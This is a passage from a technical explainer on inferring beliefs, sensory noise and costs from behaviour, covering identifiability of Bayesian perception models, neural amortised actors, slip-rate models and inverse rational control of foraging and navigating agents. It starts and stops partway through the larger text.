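The condition requires that swapping the information between two decisions does not raise the total payoff, and the same holds for longer cycles of decisions. Suppose a participant has to say which of two equally probable pictures she saw. She is right 70% of the time for a prize of 10 and 60% of the time for a prize of 20. Her expected total is 7 + 12 = 19, but it would have been 6 + 14 = 20 with the accuracies swapped, so no cost of attention can explain her choices. If she is instead right 60% of the time for the small prize and 70% for the large one, her choices satisfy the condition. The analyst can then also infer that the extra accuracy costs her between 1 and 2, because she declined it when it was worth 1 and chose it when it was worth 2.

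Caplin and Dean (2014), in a working paper with the same title, report that the test covers rational inattention, step-by-step processing of signals, and search. They also ran experiments to collect such data, and in simple cases participants adjusted their attention to incentives as the theory requires. Passing the test shows only a little, since the theory allows any cost of attention, however odd.

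All these calculations use a known prior. Without it, we can infer from Ada's record only that the product of her prior odds of rain and the net benefit of an umbrella in the wet is between 0.65 and 1.33. A prior of 0.2 with a loss of 4 and a prior of 0.1 with a loss of 7.75 both give a product of 0.75, so we again can't separate her beliefs from her objective. Experimenters avoid this problem by drawing the state at odds they announce. They can also choose states that nobody cares about, such as whether a screen shows more red dots than blue, so that a dollar is worth the same in each. They still have to assume that participants believe the announced odds.

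## How can a perceiver's expectations, sensory noise and cost of errors be told apart?

A participant sees a striped patch flash on a screen, then turns a knob until a line matches the tilt of the stripes. Her answers depend on three things the experimenter cannot see, even though her situation looks much simpler than Mr Smith's and nothing in her life depends on the tilt. She may expect some tilts more than others, whatever the experimenter has told her. Her visual system registers some tilts more precisely than others. She also has her own way of weighing errors, because nobody has said whether one error of ten degrees is worse than ten errors of one degree.

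Perception researchers usually describe her with the Bayesian observer model, in which "observer" is their word for the agent. It starts with an encoding,

$$m=F(\theta)+\varepsilon,$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the true tilt, $F$ converts it to a position on an internal scale, and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian sensory noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The result $m$ is her internal measurement. Where $F$ is steep, neighbouring tilts land far apart on the internal scale and the noise rarely confuses them. The Fisher information

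$$J(\theta)=\frac{F'(\theta)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

expresses this precision, and $1/\sqrt{J}$ is roughly the size of the noise in degrees. If $J$ is 0.04 at an oblique tilt, the noise there amounts to 5 degrees. If $J$ is four times higher at vertical, it amounts to 2.5 degrees.

The participant then combines the measurement with her prior $q(\theta)$ by Bayes' rule and reports the estimate with the lowest expected loss. Researchers commonly take the loss to be $|\text{error}|^p$. With $p=2$ the best estimate is the mean of her posterior, and with $p=1$ it is the median. Higher exponents penalise large errors so heavily that she mainly guards against the worst case. In some models she instead reports the most probable tilt, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Turning the knob then adds motor noise.

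### The charge of degeneracy

Written out, the participant chooses the estimate $a$ that minimises

$$\int P(m\mid\theta)\,q(\theta)\,L(a,\theta)\,d\theta.$$

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar pointed out in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* (2014) that multiplying the three factors in this expression by any three positive functions of $\theta$ whose product is constant leaves the best estimate unchanged for every measurement. The estimates are therefore ambiguous in the same way as Mr Smith's bets. For example, someone who expects vertical stripes twice as often as other tilts behaves exactly like someone who expects all tilts equally but minds errors about vertical stripes twice as much.

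Researchers get round this by restricting the form of the three parts or by measuring one of them separately. Acerbi and colleagues wanted to know which restrictions work before anyone runs an experiment. They built a flexible family of simulated participants, with a prior made of 15 overlapping bell curves and a loss function that could be narrow, broad or lopsided. They then picked a reference participant $\theta^*$ with plausible parameters and asked how well every other participant $\theta$ in the family would explain data from her (here $\theta$ is again a list of parameters). Over $N$ trials in which stimulus $i$ has frequency $P_i$, the expected support for $\theta$ is proportional to

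$$\exp\Big(-N\sum_i P_i\,D_i(\theta^*,\theta)\Big),$$

where $D_i$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two participants' distributions of responses to stimulus $i$ are. If some very different participant also gets high support, the experiment cannot recover the parameters reliably. The method does the job of parameter recovery without simulating thousands of separate datasets.

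They first applied it to a timing task in which people see an interval between two flashes and reproduce its length. The basic design had 500 trials with intervals of 494 to 847 milliseconds and 500 with intervals of 847 to 1,200. With this design, the centre of the inferred prior was fairly accurate, but the prior was much too narrow because sensory noise and motor noise traded off against each other.

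In a simplified version, suppose the participant's sensory noise is 10% of the interval, her prior has a spread of 20%, and her motor noise is 7%. On a logarithmic scale, she gives her measurement a weight of $0.2^2/(0.2^2+0.1^2)$, or 0.8, and her responses have a variance of $0.8^2\cdot0.1^2+0.07^2$, or 0.0113. A participant with sensory noise of 8%, a prior spread of 16% and motor noise of 8.5% has the same weight and variance. An analyst who attributes too much of the scatter to motor noise will therefore infer too narrow a prior.

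Doubling the trials in one of the two ranges helped only slightly, and feedback that encouraged a narrower loss function made the problem considerably worse. Measuring motor noise in a separate task removed most of the problem, and that design had a 79% chance of reconstructing the prior better than the other three. The data constrained the width of the loss function so weakly that Acerbi and colleagues advised caution about published claims about people's loss functions in timing tasks.

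Their other case was speed perception, where researchers had concluded from earlier experiments that people expect objects to move slowly. The simulations recovered this prior with good accuracy, even when the participant could be wrong about her own noise. The speed experiment showed its stimuli at two levels of contrast, so it had two levels of sensory noise, while the timing experiment had one. Acerbi and colleagues did not single out this difference as the reason for the good recovery, but later theory suggests that it matters a great deal.

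### Recovering the encoding and the prior

Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) developed that theory in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*. They let the prior and the encoding be any smooth curves, and prove what could be inferred about them from unlimited data when sensory noise is small. They then use simulations to test how far the results hold with realistic noise and numbers of trials.

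The encoding is the easy part. Show the participant a tilt $\theta$ and, on another occasion, a slightly larger tilt $\theta+h$, and count how often she reports the second as larger. Without motor noise,

$$\sqrt{J(\theta)}\approx\sqrt{4\pi}\;\frac{d}{dh}P\big(\hat\theta(\theta+h)>\hat\theta(\theta)\big)\Big|_{h=0},$$

with an error that shrinks exponentially as the noise gets smaller. If an extra degree of tilt raises this proportion from 50% to 56%, $\sqrt{J}$ is about 3.54 × 0.06, or 0.21 per degree, and her sensory noise amounts to about 4.7 degrees. Her prior and her loss function drop out because they only stretch or shift the scale on which she reports. A larger measurement still produces a larger report, so the order of two reports reveals the order of the two measurements.

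To recover the prior, the analyst uses the bias, which is the average report minus the true tilt. If the loss is the squared error and the noise is small,

$$\text{Bias}(\theta)=\frac{1}{J(\theta)}\,\big(\log q(\theta)\big)'+\left(\frac{1}{J(\theta)}\right)'.$$

The first term shifts her reports towards tilts she considers more probable, and shifts them further where her measurements are less precise. The second term moves her reports away from the tilts she sees best. This happens because the noise is symmetric on the internal scale, but converting it back to degrees stretches the side where the encoding is coarser. Someone who sees vertical most sharply will therefore exaggerate small departures from vertical, even if she considers all tilts equally probable.

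The analyst already has $J$ from the order of the reports and can measure the bias directly, so the only unknown in the equation is the slope of the log prior. Adding up the slopes gives the prior. Hahn and colleagues prove that this method also works for any other known exponent. In a simulation with a known squared-error loss, 1,000 trials were enough to recover the basic shapes of the prior and the encoding. With more noise, they could still recover the encoding, but not the finer details of the prior.

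### A flat prior in disguise

Nobody usually knows the participant's exponent, and then one level of small noise isn't enough. Hahn and colleagues prove that a prior $q_1$ with exponent $p_1$ fits the data as well as exponent $p_2$ with the prior

$$q_2(\theta)\;\propto\;q_1(\theta)\,J(\theta)^{(p_2-p_1)/4}.$$

The bias formula explains why. Together with this result, it implies that for a general exponent $p$ the second term of the bias is $-(\log J)'/J$ multiplied by $(p+2)/4$. This has the same form as the first term, so multiplying the prior by a power of $J$ can cancel any change in the factor. Hahn and colleagues list the MAP estimate as the limit in which $p$ goes to 0, but the correct value in the formula is $p=-1$.

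Suppose a participant has a flat prior and a squared-error loss, and their Fisher information $J$ is four times as high at vertical and horizontal as at oblique tilts. For each rule, the table gives the bias that would occur with a flat prior at a tilt where $1/J$ grows by one square degree per degree away from vertical. It also gives the prior an analyst would infer by assuming that rule.

| Rule the analyst assumes | Exponent in the formula | Bias away from vertical with a flat prior | Inferred prior at vertical, relative to oblique |
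|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable tilt (MAP) | −1 | 0.25 degrees | 0.35 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 0.75 degrees | 0.71 |
| Squared error (true) | 2 | 1 degree | 1 |
| Fourth power | 4 | 1.5 degrees | 2 |
| Eighth power | 8 | 2.5 degrees | 8 |

An analyst who assumes the fourth power expects a bias of 1.5 degrees but finds only 1. He explains the half-degree difference with a prior that favours vertical two to one. If he assumes the eighth power, he concludes that she expects vertical stripes eight times as often as oblique ones. Both priors look plausible because buildings and trees contain many vertical lines, and the data would not contradict either. In a simulation with 10,000 trials at one noise level, the fit to new data did not identify the true exponent.

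In the special case where the participant sees all tilts equally precisely, $J$ is constant and every exponent yields the same prior. The analyst still can't tell which exponent the participant uses.

### Why several noise levels help

An experimenter can increase sensory noise by shortening the flash or lowering the contrast. Hahn and colleagues prove that two different levels of small noise are enough to recover the encoding $F$, the prior and the exponent for almost every participant in their family of models. The experimenter need not know either noise level, but the encoding must be the same at both.

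A second noise level helps identify the exponent because of small terms that the approximate bias formula leaves out. Both terms in the formula are proportional to $\sigma^2$, so doubling the noise variance doubles them under every explanation in the table, but the omitted terms grow faster. At one noise level, the analyst can hide a discrepancy in the omitted terms by adjusting the prior slightly, since the prior is a whole curve and he has only one curve of biases to fit. With two noise levels, the same prior has to fit two curves, which it usually can't do if the exponent is wrong.

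The relevant information is in small corrections that are hard to measure, so the simulations are at least as important as the proof. Hahn and colleagues varied the number of trials from 2,000 to 40,000. With one noise level, even 40,000 trials did not always identify the loss function. Two levels worked better, especially when one was high and the other low, and with four levels the best fit was generally the true exponent or one close to it. Going from one noise level to four could help more than doubling the number of trials. The experimenter can also add noise to the stimulus, for instance by showing many small patches with slightly different tilts. In theory this works unless the encoding is entirely uniform, but it was less effective in simulations because it blurs the responses and weakens the parts of the bias that depend on the loss.

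Motor noise doesn't invalidate the result as long as it is symmetric and equally large for all stimuli. In the timing task, motor noise grows with the interval, as sensory noise does, which is why Acerbi and colleagues found the two hard to separate.

The original degeneracy objection still holds in one case. A person who minds errors about vertical stripes twice as much behaves exactly like someone who expects vertical stripes twice as often, at every noise level. Hahn and colleagues exclude her by assuming that the loss depends only on the size of the error, much as Savage excluded Mr Smith by assuming that utility depends only on the consequence. The assumption is easier to accept for the tilt of a patch than for the death of a wife, but a perceiver's reports cannot confirm it.

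### Intervals, where more noise levels don't help

"Almost every participant" means that if the prior and the encoding were drawn at random and independently of each other, the chance of getting an unidentifiable pair would be zero. But evolution and experience don't shape them independently. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, the brain uses its limited precision on the most common stimuli, which would tie the encoding to the statistics of the environment. Hahn and colleagues found that one of the most popular models in the field is among the unidentifiable exceptions.

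This model describes how people judge intervals, distances and other magnitudes. By Weber's law, sensory noise grows in proportion to the magnitude, so the encoding is logarithmic. If the prior is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the interval has a bell-shaped distribution, the algebra is short. Let the prior have its median at $\mu_0$ and a spread of $\sigma_0$ on the log scale, and convert the measurement $m$ back to milliseconds. Then

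$$\log\hat\theta=w\log m+(1-w)\,(\log\mu_0+c\,\sigma_0^2),\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The loss function enters only through $c$, which is ½ for squared error, 0 for absolute error and −1 for the MAP estimate. More noise lowers the weight $w$ of the measurement but does not change the last bracket, which contains both the centre of the prior and the effect of the loss function. Varying the noise level can therefore be used to estimate the sum in the bracket, but not its two parts separately.

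If $\sigma_0$ is 0.2, three participants with different losses and priors can give the same estimates. The first has a squared-error loss and a prior centred on 700 milliseconds, the second has an absolute-error loss and a prior centred on 714, and the third reports the most probable interval and has a prior centred on 743. For a measurement of 900 milliseconds, all three report 859 when the noise is 10% and 802 when it is 20%.

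Hahn and colleagues tested the prediction on data from a 2018 study by Remington and colleagues, in which people reproduced intervals from a limited range. A Weber's-law encoding with a prior close to lognormal described the responses well, but the likelihoods for different loss functions were virtually identical. This was expected in any case, because the experiment had only one noise level. They therefore simulated the same task with four noise levels, but the loss function was just as hard to identify.

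One proposal is to change the participant's prior. If she first practises with intervals that cluster around two different lengths, she may come to expect two clusters. Her posterior is then no longer lognormal, and the exact cancellation fails. In a simulated experiment of this kind with four noise levels, the fit recovered both the true loss function and the two-peaked prior. With one noise level it did not, so the experimenter would need to vary the noise as well as change the prior. Nobody has yet run this experiment on people, and it would work only if the training changed their prior or their encoding without changing their loss function.

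The form of the prior in timing tasks is open to dispute. *Conceptually plausible Bayesian inference in interval timing* notes that various Bayesian models have reproduced human timing accurately. One uses a bell-shaped prior whose width varies with how strongly a person's responses gravitate towards the average interval. In such a model, part of this tendency comes from memory, whereas in other models all of it comes from sensory noise.

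### Ten thousand judgements of tilt

The prediction for tilt judgements is more promising, and suitable data already existed. In an experiment published by De Gardelle, Kouider and Sackur in 2010, people reproduced the tilt of striped patches after seeing them for 20, 40, 80, 160 or 1,000 milliseconds. The five durations gave five levels of sensory noise, and the experiment had 9,936 trials in all.

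Hahn and colleagues first fitted the encoding separately to 1,000 trials from each exposure time. Every fit showed higher precision near vertical and horizontal. When they divided each precision curve by its total, the five curves nearly coincided, as they should if a shorter exposure adds noise without changing $F$. The average curve also resembled an independent measurement, from another experiment, of the smallest difference in tilt that people could detect. It resembled the distribution of tilts in photographs too, as the efficient coding hypothesis predicts. Total precision rose most between 80 and 160 milliseconds and only mildly after that. The eye usually rests on one point for 200 to 300 milliseconds during a visual search, so the levelling-off may reflect how long a single glance lasts.

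They then compared loss functions by log-likelihood. With 2,000 trials from a single exposure time, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst exponents generally differed by less than 5. The difference could exceed 20 when the same number of trials was divided between two exposure times, provided the two conditions differed strongly in total precision. In natural logarithms, a difference of 5 makes the data about 150 times as probable under one exponent as under the other, and a difference of 20 makes them nearly 500 million times as probable. Since a single exposure time gave a difference of less than 5 even between the best and worst exponents, neighbouring exponents would have been much harder to tell apart.

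A high exponent, such as 8, and a nearly uniform prior best fit all the trials together. The high exponent suggests that participants tolerated small errors and guarded against large ones. Their prior matched the even spread of tilts in the experiment, while their encoding matched the tilts found outside the laboratory, which suggests that expectations adapt faster than encoding.

Under this result, if $J$ is four times higher at vertical, an analyst who makes the conventional assumption of squared-error loss would multiply the flat prior there by $4^{(2-8)/4}$, or one-eighth. He would wrongly conclude that people expect oblique lines eight times as often as vertical ones, yet his model would fit data from a single exposure time about as well as the true one.

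Even a well-identified prior may not exist separately in anyone's head. *A nonlinear updating algorithm captures suboptimal inference* points out that simpler procedures, with no direct access to priors, likelihoods or costs, can produce Bayes-optimal behaviour in most experiments. Hahn and colleagues assume that the participant is Bayesian, and recommend checking whether simulations of the fitted model reproduce the biases and variability in her responses. A model can pass that check and still misdescribe the mechanism. The mechanism could matter in an unfamiliar task, where someone with separate priors and costs could respond well at once, while someone with a simpler procedure might first have to learn a new one.

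### When the estimate is a throw

People often express an estimate through an action that takes effort or can go wrong. A person throwing a bean bag at a target may fall short because she underestimates the distance, because she dislikes overshooting, or because a long throw is tiring. Her own motor noise matters too. If her throws vary in proportion to their length, a long aim scatters more than a short one, and with a squared-error loss and lognormal noise she does best to aim at

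$$a^*=E[s\mid m]\;e^{-3\sigma_r^2/2},$$

where $E[s\mid m]$ is the average distance under her posterior and $\sigma_r$ is her motor noise on the log scale. With motor noise of 23%, she should aim about 8% short.

Squared error is one of the few losses for which such a formula exists. For most others, a computer has to search for the best aim and repeat the search for every measurement and every set of parameters the analyst considers. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, avoid this by training a small neural network in advance and reusing it, which is what "amortised" means. The network takes in the agent's parameters and her measurement and outputs an aim. For each training example, they draw possible distances from her posterior, add random motor noise to the network's aim, compute her average cost, and adjust the network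 to lower it. They don't need to know the correct aim, because they train the network on the agent's own cost function.

Training took about ten minutes. The trained network then replaces the search inside an ordinary Bayesian analysis of the agent, in which drawing 20,000 samples from the posterior over her parameters took ten seconds for a typical set of 60 trials. Where an exact formula existed, the network recovered parameters just as accurately. (A moving target that the hand has to follow raises further problems, since noise and effort then act at every moment.)

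Because the method takes little computation, Straub and colleagues could use it to examine which parameters are hard to tell apart. They simulated a thrower for whom overshooting was about two and a half times as costly as undershooting by the same distance. The posterior included the true values, but it also included combinations of a more symmetric cost and a prior centred on nearer targets. Across 100 simulated datasets, fixing either the cost or the prior at its true value improved the estimates of the other. They also found that they could estimate essentially only the ratio of the prior's width to the sensory noise from the data, because that ratio largely determines how much the thrower relies on the prior and how much on the sensory evidence. They therefore fixed the sensory noise at its true value when testing their method, as an experimenter could do after measuring it separately.

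An aversion to effort can similarly be mistaken for a prior favouring near targets, and here testing at a second level of sensory noise tells them apart. Let the cost be $\beta(s-r)^2+(1-\beta)r^2$, where $s$ is the distance of the target and $r$ the distance thrown. A thrower with $\beta=0.9$ aims 10% shorter than she would if effort didn't matter, whatever her sensory noise. A prior favouring near targets shortens her throws more when the noise is higher, because she then gives the prior more weight. In one simulation the prior had a spread of 0.2 and a centre of 1.5, and the sensory noise was either 0.1 or 0.2, so the prior got a weight of 0.2 or 0.5. To imitate the effect of effort at the lower noise level, the prior's centre would have to be multiplied by $0.9^{1/0.2}\approx0.59$, which gives 0.89. At the higher level it would have to fall only to 1.2, so no single prior can imitate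 the effect at both levels.

Straub and colleagues recovered the prior and the effort cost with good precision from 45 trials at each of two noise levels, whereas 90 trials at either level alone left both more uncertain. Wei and Hahn had proposed using several noise levels in this way in a 2024 conference abstract, *The Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perceptual Decision*. The simulated thrower belongs to the exceptional set because she has Weber's-law noise and a lognormal prior. Two noise levels still suffice because the exponent was fixed at 2 and the only unknown cost was effort. If the analyst also had to find the exponent, the interval-timing problem would return.

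Results from real data were less clear. Straub and colleagues fitted seven cost functions to people who threw bean bags, slid a simulated puck towards a target or produced a given force, and discussed one person from each task. The bean-bag thrower's inferred prior was centred near the true average distance of the targets, and an asymmetric cost function fitted slightly better than the rest. For the person sliding the puck, the comparison of cost functions was inconclusive. For the person producing forces, the centre of the inferred prior differed greatly between cost functions, so an analyst who tried only one would have been overconfident about the prior.

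### Misperceiving and misreporting

Many experiments ask participants for a choice instead of an estimate. For example, a participant sees two patches and presses a button to say which has the higher contrast. She may press the wrong button because sensory noise made her misjudge the contrasts, or because she decided correctly but her finger slipped.

Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, separate the two in a model with three parameters. The participant perceives the difference in contrast $c$ with a constant bias $\eta$ and sensory noise $\sigma$. She decides on "right" whenever the perceived difference is positive, and with probability $\lambda$ she then presses the opposite button. This last step is action noise, since it comes after the decision. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution,

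$$P(\text{right}\mid c)=\lambda+(1-2\lambda)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c+\eta}{\sigma}\right).$$

Sensory noise makes the curve shallower but has no effect when the difference is obvious, whereas action noise causes the same proportion of slips at every contrast. At a contrast difference of 0.2, a participant with sensory noise of 0.2 and a 10% rate of slips presses "right" on 77% of trials, and so does a participant with sensory noise of 0.27 and no slips. At the maximum difference of 1, the first presses "right" on 90% of trials and the second on practically all of them. Very easy trials therefore distinguish the two kinds of noise, as the driest days distinguished Bea's noisy choices from Ada's.

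The parameters are harder to separate when sensory noise is very high, because even the largest difference in contrast isn't obvious and the curve never levels off within the range of the experiment. In simulations with 300 trials per participant, Ostwald and colleagues recovered all three parameters well when the rate of slips was low. At the highest level of sensory noise, they tended to overestimate low and moderate rates of slips. Recovery broke down when the rate of slips was high, and at a rate of 50% button presses are random and carry no information about perception.

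They also fitted the model to 59 people, who chose the correct side on 83% of trials on average. Estimated slip rates were between 0 and 16%, well within the range where the parameters can be recovered, and most estimates of sensory noise were between 0.1 and 0.6. Fitting the model to new data simulated from the fitted values recovered roughly the same parameters. Adding a constant bias improved the model's description of only about half the participants.

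The meaning of that bias is less certain. The model assumes that participants consider both sides equally likely and care equally about being right on either, which matches how the experimenters chose the sides and paid for answers. But suppose someone with sensory noise of 0.2 has no sensory bias and expects the higher contrast on the right with a probability of 0.7. She should answer "right" whenever the perceived difference exceeds about −0.1, which makes her answers indistinguishable from those of someone with a sensory bias of 0.1. Ostwald and colleagues estimated biases of between 0.1 and 0.2 in size for most of the participants whose model needed this parameter.

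A second noise level would also help here. If the experimenter shortened the exposure until the sensory noise doubled, the shift due to expectation would double too, while a constant sensory bias would stay at 0.1. The second noise level would not distinguish an expectation of 0.7 from a seven-to-three preference for being correct about the right-hand side, because her decision depends only on the product of probability and value. Hahn and colleagues show that, for comparisons between two noisy stimuli, three noise levels give the same guarantee that two give for direct estimates, again provided the loss depends only on the size of the error. Preliminary simulations suggest that such comparisons may also need more trials, since a button press gives much less information than a knob setting.

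## How are beliefs and rewards recovered from an agent that plans under uncertainty?

When an animal looks for food, where it goes now affects what it can see, reach and learn later, unlike in the tilt task, where each judgement takes seconds and each patch is unrelated to the last. The animal's actions depend on what it believes at each moment, how it expects the world to change, and how much it values each outcome. The analyst has to estimate all three from one long record of behaviour.

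Inverse rational control is a method for recovering beliefs and rewards from an agent that plans under uncertainty. The neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow, who developed it with colleagues, said in an interview that by "rational" he means "optimal but for the wrong model" (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021, *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour*). The agent solves a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which may differ from the one the experimenter built. Its actions can therefore be optimal under its own model and still get it less food than it could have had.

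The analyst builds a family of artificial agents, each following the policy that would be best given its own preferences and assumptions about how the world works. The analyst then puts the agents into the real task and looks for the one that acts most like the animal. The analyst uses that agent's assumptions, preferences and moment-to-moment beliefs as estimates of the animal's.

The list $\theta$ that picks out one member of the family has four kinds of entry: how the agent thinks the world changes, how reliable it thinks its observations are, how much it values each reward, and what each action costs it. A separate list, $\phi$, describes the real task, and the experimenter knows it. Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the dynamics as known and estimates the rewards, while inverse optimal control often does the reverse. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational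 Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, concede that estimating both is in general an ill-posed problem, which a sufficiently constrained model can make solvable. (Other researchers had already estimated both for agents that see the state.)

### Two boxes of food

In 2018, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated forager with two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and the box's colour is an ambiguous sign of whether there is food inside. At each time step, the forager can press a button to open the box where it stands, move, or do nothing. It knows the structure of the task but assumes the wrong values for its parameters.

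| Quantity | Real task, boxes 1 and 2 | Forager's internal model, boxes 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per step that food appears | 0.15 and 0.10 | 0.20 and 0.15 |
| Chance per step that food disappears | 0.05 and 0.04 | 0.10 and 0.08 |

Two other numbers, the same for both boxes, set how the colours depend on the food. They are 0.4 and 0.6 in the real task but 0.42 and 0.66 in the forager's model. A wider gap between the numbers makes the colours a clearer cue, so the forager trusts them slightly too much.

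There is no true objective to compare the forager's with. Food adds 1 to its reward, pressing the button subtracts 0.3, and each step of travel subtracts 0.2. The boxes are two steps apart. Resting at a spot in the middle, where the animal can groom itself, adds 0.2 per step. Its choices follow the softmax rule with a temperature of 0.2 (an inverse temperature of 5).

Opening a box leaves it empty, so the forager's belief that it holds food drops to zero. If $g$ is the chance that food appears and $d$ the chance that it disappears, and the forager ignores the colours, its belief after $k$ steps is

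$$b_k=\frac{g}{g+d}\big(1-(1-g-d)^k\big).$$

Three steps after emptying box 1, the forager believes there is a 44% chance that the box contains food, when the true chance is 37%. After ten steps, it estimates the chance at 65%, when the true chance is 67%. After a very long time, its belief levels off at 67%, while the true chance reaches 75%. The forager therefore has a reason to return too early, and it slightly undervalues a box it has left alone for a long time. An observer who assumed that the forager knew the true rates would have to attribute both habits to its preferences.

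### Planning with beliefs

The forager cannot plan as if it knew where the food was, but it does know its own belief. Treating the belief as the state turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP, called a belief MDP, in which the value of an action is

$$Q(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(b',a').$$

The first sum is the immediate reward the agent expects, averaged over the states it considers possible. The second sum runs over everything the agent might observe next. For each observation $o$, the agent works out the belief $b'$ it would then have and the best action from there. The maximum is inside the second sum because the agent will choose that action after seeing the observation, which gives information a value.

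Suppose the forager believes there is a 25% chance that the box in front of it holds food. Opening it at once would lose 0.05 on average, since the expected reward is 0.25 and the cost is 0.3. Wu and colleagues draw the five colours from a binomial distribution. With the task's true settings, the reddest colour is about five times as likely when there is food as when there is none, and the next reddest is a little over twice as likely. Seeing the reddest would raise the forager's belief to 63%, and seeing the next reddest would raise it to 43%. If the forager looks at the colour first and opens the box only for those two, it gains about 0.04 on average.

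Beliefs can take any value between 0 and 1, so Wu and colleagues divide them into a limited number of bins and solve the belief MDP with standard methods. They argue that this loses little realism, because an animal can hardly distinguish 70% confidence from 80%. They assume the analyst records every colour the forager sees, but they also let the forager's belief drift at random between neighbouring bins, so the analyst cannot calculate it exactly and has to infer it.

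### Alternating between beliefs and parameters

If the analyst knew the forager's beliefs, estimating the parameters would be fairly easy, and vice versa. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess about the parameters, then alternates between estimating the beliefs and re-estimating the parameters.

In the expectation step, the analyst holds the current guess $\theta_{\text{old}}$ fixed and works out how probable every path of beliefs is, given the recorded observations and actions. A belief that the box is probably empty becomes less plausible if the forager then opens it. In the maximisation step, the analyst changes $\theta$ to increase

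$$\Big\langle \sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid b_t,\theta)+\sum_t\log P(b_{t+1}\mid b_t,a_t,o_{t+1},\theta)\Big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over the belief paths from the expectation step. The rest of the likelihood depends only on the real task, so it drops out. The second sum, which describes how beliefs change, depends on the internal model alone. The policy in the first sum depends on the internal model and the objective together. This asymmetry gives the analyst some hope of separating them.

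A small change in the assumed rate of food changes the value of every action in every belief, because each value includes the values of later actions. Wu and colleagues differentiate the equation for $Q$ and solve for all these effects at once to find which direction to move $\theta$. They need the softmax rule for this because a perfectly optimal policy jumps from one action to another and has no derivative. Each round raises the likelihood until the algorithm reaches a maximum. This may be only a local maximum, in which case small steps never reach the better explanation elsewhere.

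After 5,000 time steps of behaviour, the estimates were close to the forager's parameters. In the estimated model, food appeared too often and disappeared too rarely, and the penalty for pressing the button was too high. These errors offset each other, because expecting more food would make the forager open the boxes more often, while a higher penalty would make it open them less often.

The same trade-off appears in a much simpler task with one box, no colours and nowhere to rest. Suppose a forager wants the highest average payoff per step. If it knows the true rates for box 1 and its cost per press is 0.15, it should press on every fourth step. If it instead believes the mistaken rates in the table and its cost per press is 0.3, it should do the same. Colours and a second box help to separate the explanations, because the forager then has to decide after many different combinations of waits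 and cues.

Wu and colleagues also simulated a new forager with the estimated parameters. It chose each action about as often as the original, spent similar amounts of time in each place, and left similar intervals between presses. This agreement suggests that the estimates predict behaviour well, but it is weaker evidence that they are correct, because errors in the parameters could offset each other and leave behaviour unchanged. The strong correlation between the inferred and true beliefs is better evidence, although an analyst can only make that comparison with a simulated agent.

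### Catching fireflies

Dividing continuous quantities into bins becomes impractical when the agent moves freely, because a belief must assign a probability to every combination of bins. Five quantities, such as two coordinates, a heading and two speeds, make 100,000 combinations with only ten bins each. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) developed a version of inverse rational control for such tasks in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, building on the earlier paper of the same title by Daptardar and colleagues.

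The test case is a navigation task that neuroscientists already use with monkeys. A target called a firefly appears briefly on the ground of a virtual world and then vanishes. The agent steers towards the remembered place and gets a reward if it stops close enough. The ground has a texture that flows past as the agent moves, which indicates its speed, but there are no landmarks, so the agent has to add up its movements to work out where it is. It becomes less certain of its position as it moves. An animal that habitually stops short might think it is travelling faster than it is, or might put little value on a firefly that is far away.

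Kwon and colleagues summarise a belief by a best guess and a measure of its uncertainty. An extended Kalman filter updates both. It moves the guess forward according to the agent's assumed dynamics, then corrects it towards the new observation, by a larger amount if the agent trusts its senses more. The filter is an approximation, but tests with a more flexible method suggested that it was good enough for this task.

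The policy is the harder problem, because the analyst has to solve a POMDP to judge each candidate $\theta$. Like Straub and colleagues with single throws, Kwon and colleagues avoid starting again for every candidate by training in advance on the whole family. They train two neural networks. The actor receives a belief and $\theta$ and outputs an action, and the critic estimates the value of that action for an agent with that $\theta$. They draw a new $\theta$ for every training episode and place the agent in a world that matches it, so the actor learns the best policy for every member of the family.

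Fitting a recorded agent comes afterwards. The analyst knows the agent's true path and its actions, but not what it saw, since the noise is inside its nervous system. With the current guess about $\theta$, the analyst draws $L$ possible sequences of observations and beliefs that fit the record ($L$ was 50 in the experiments), and then changes $\theta$ to increase

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t}\Big(\ln O(o_t^{(l)}\mid s_t;\theta)+\ln\pi(a_t\mid b_t^{(l)};\theta)\Big).$$

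The first term is larger for levels of sensory noise that make the imagined observations plausible, and the second is larger for parameters under which an agent with those beliefs would have acted as this one did. The analyst then draws new sequences and repeats, so the method is again EM, but with random samples in place of exact averages.

Daptardar and colleagues had used a method that needs less computation, replacing the samples with the single most likely observation at each moment. When the noise is symmetric around the truth, the most likely observation is the error-free one. The analyst then reconstructs the beliefs the agent would have had if its observations had contained no errors, and has to attribute the scatter that sensory errors caused to something else, such as decision noise. Averaging over many possible observations avoids this mistake.

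In Kwon and colleagues' test on simulated agents, the estimates closely matched the true parameters. They used 500 fireflies, with about 5 to 15 time points for each, which is realistic because animals repeat the task hundreds of times. With fewer fireflies, the likelihood surface was rougher and its peak was further from the true values. Daptardar and colleagues also computed 95% confidence intervals from the curvature of the likelihood at its peak. Wide intervals are a sign that parameters may be compensating for each other, but the intervals can't be used to detect a second peak elsewhere or an agent outside the family. The networks add another source of error. Where the actor hasn't quite learned the best policy, the analyst may attribute its failings to the animal.

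*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023) applies control theory to a similar walk towards a target, in which the agent's motor noise grows with the size of its commands.

### Reviewers, monkeys and people

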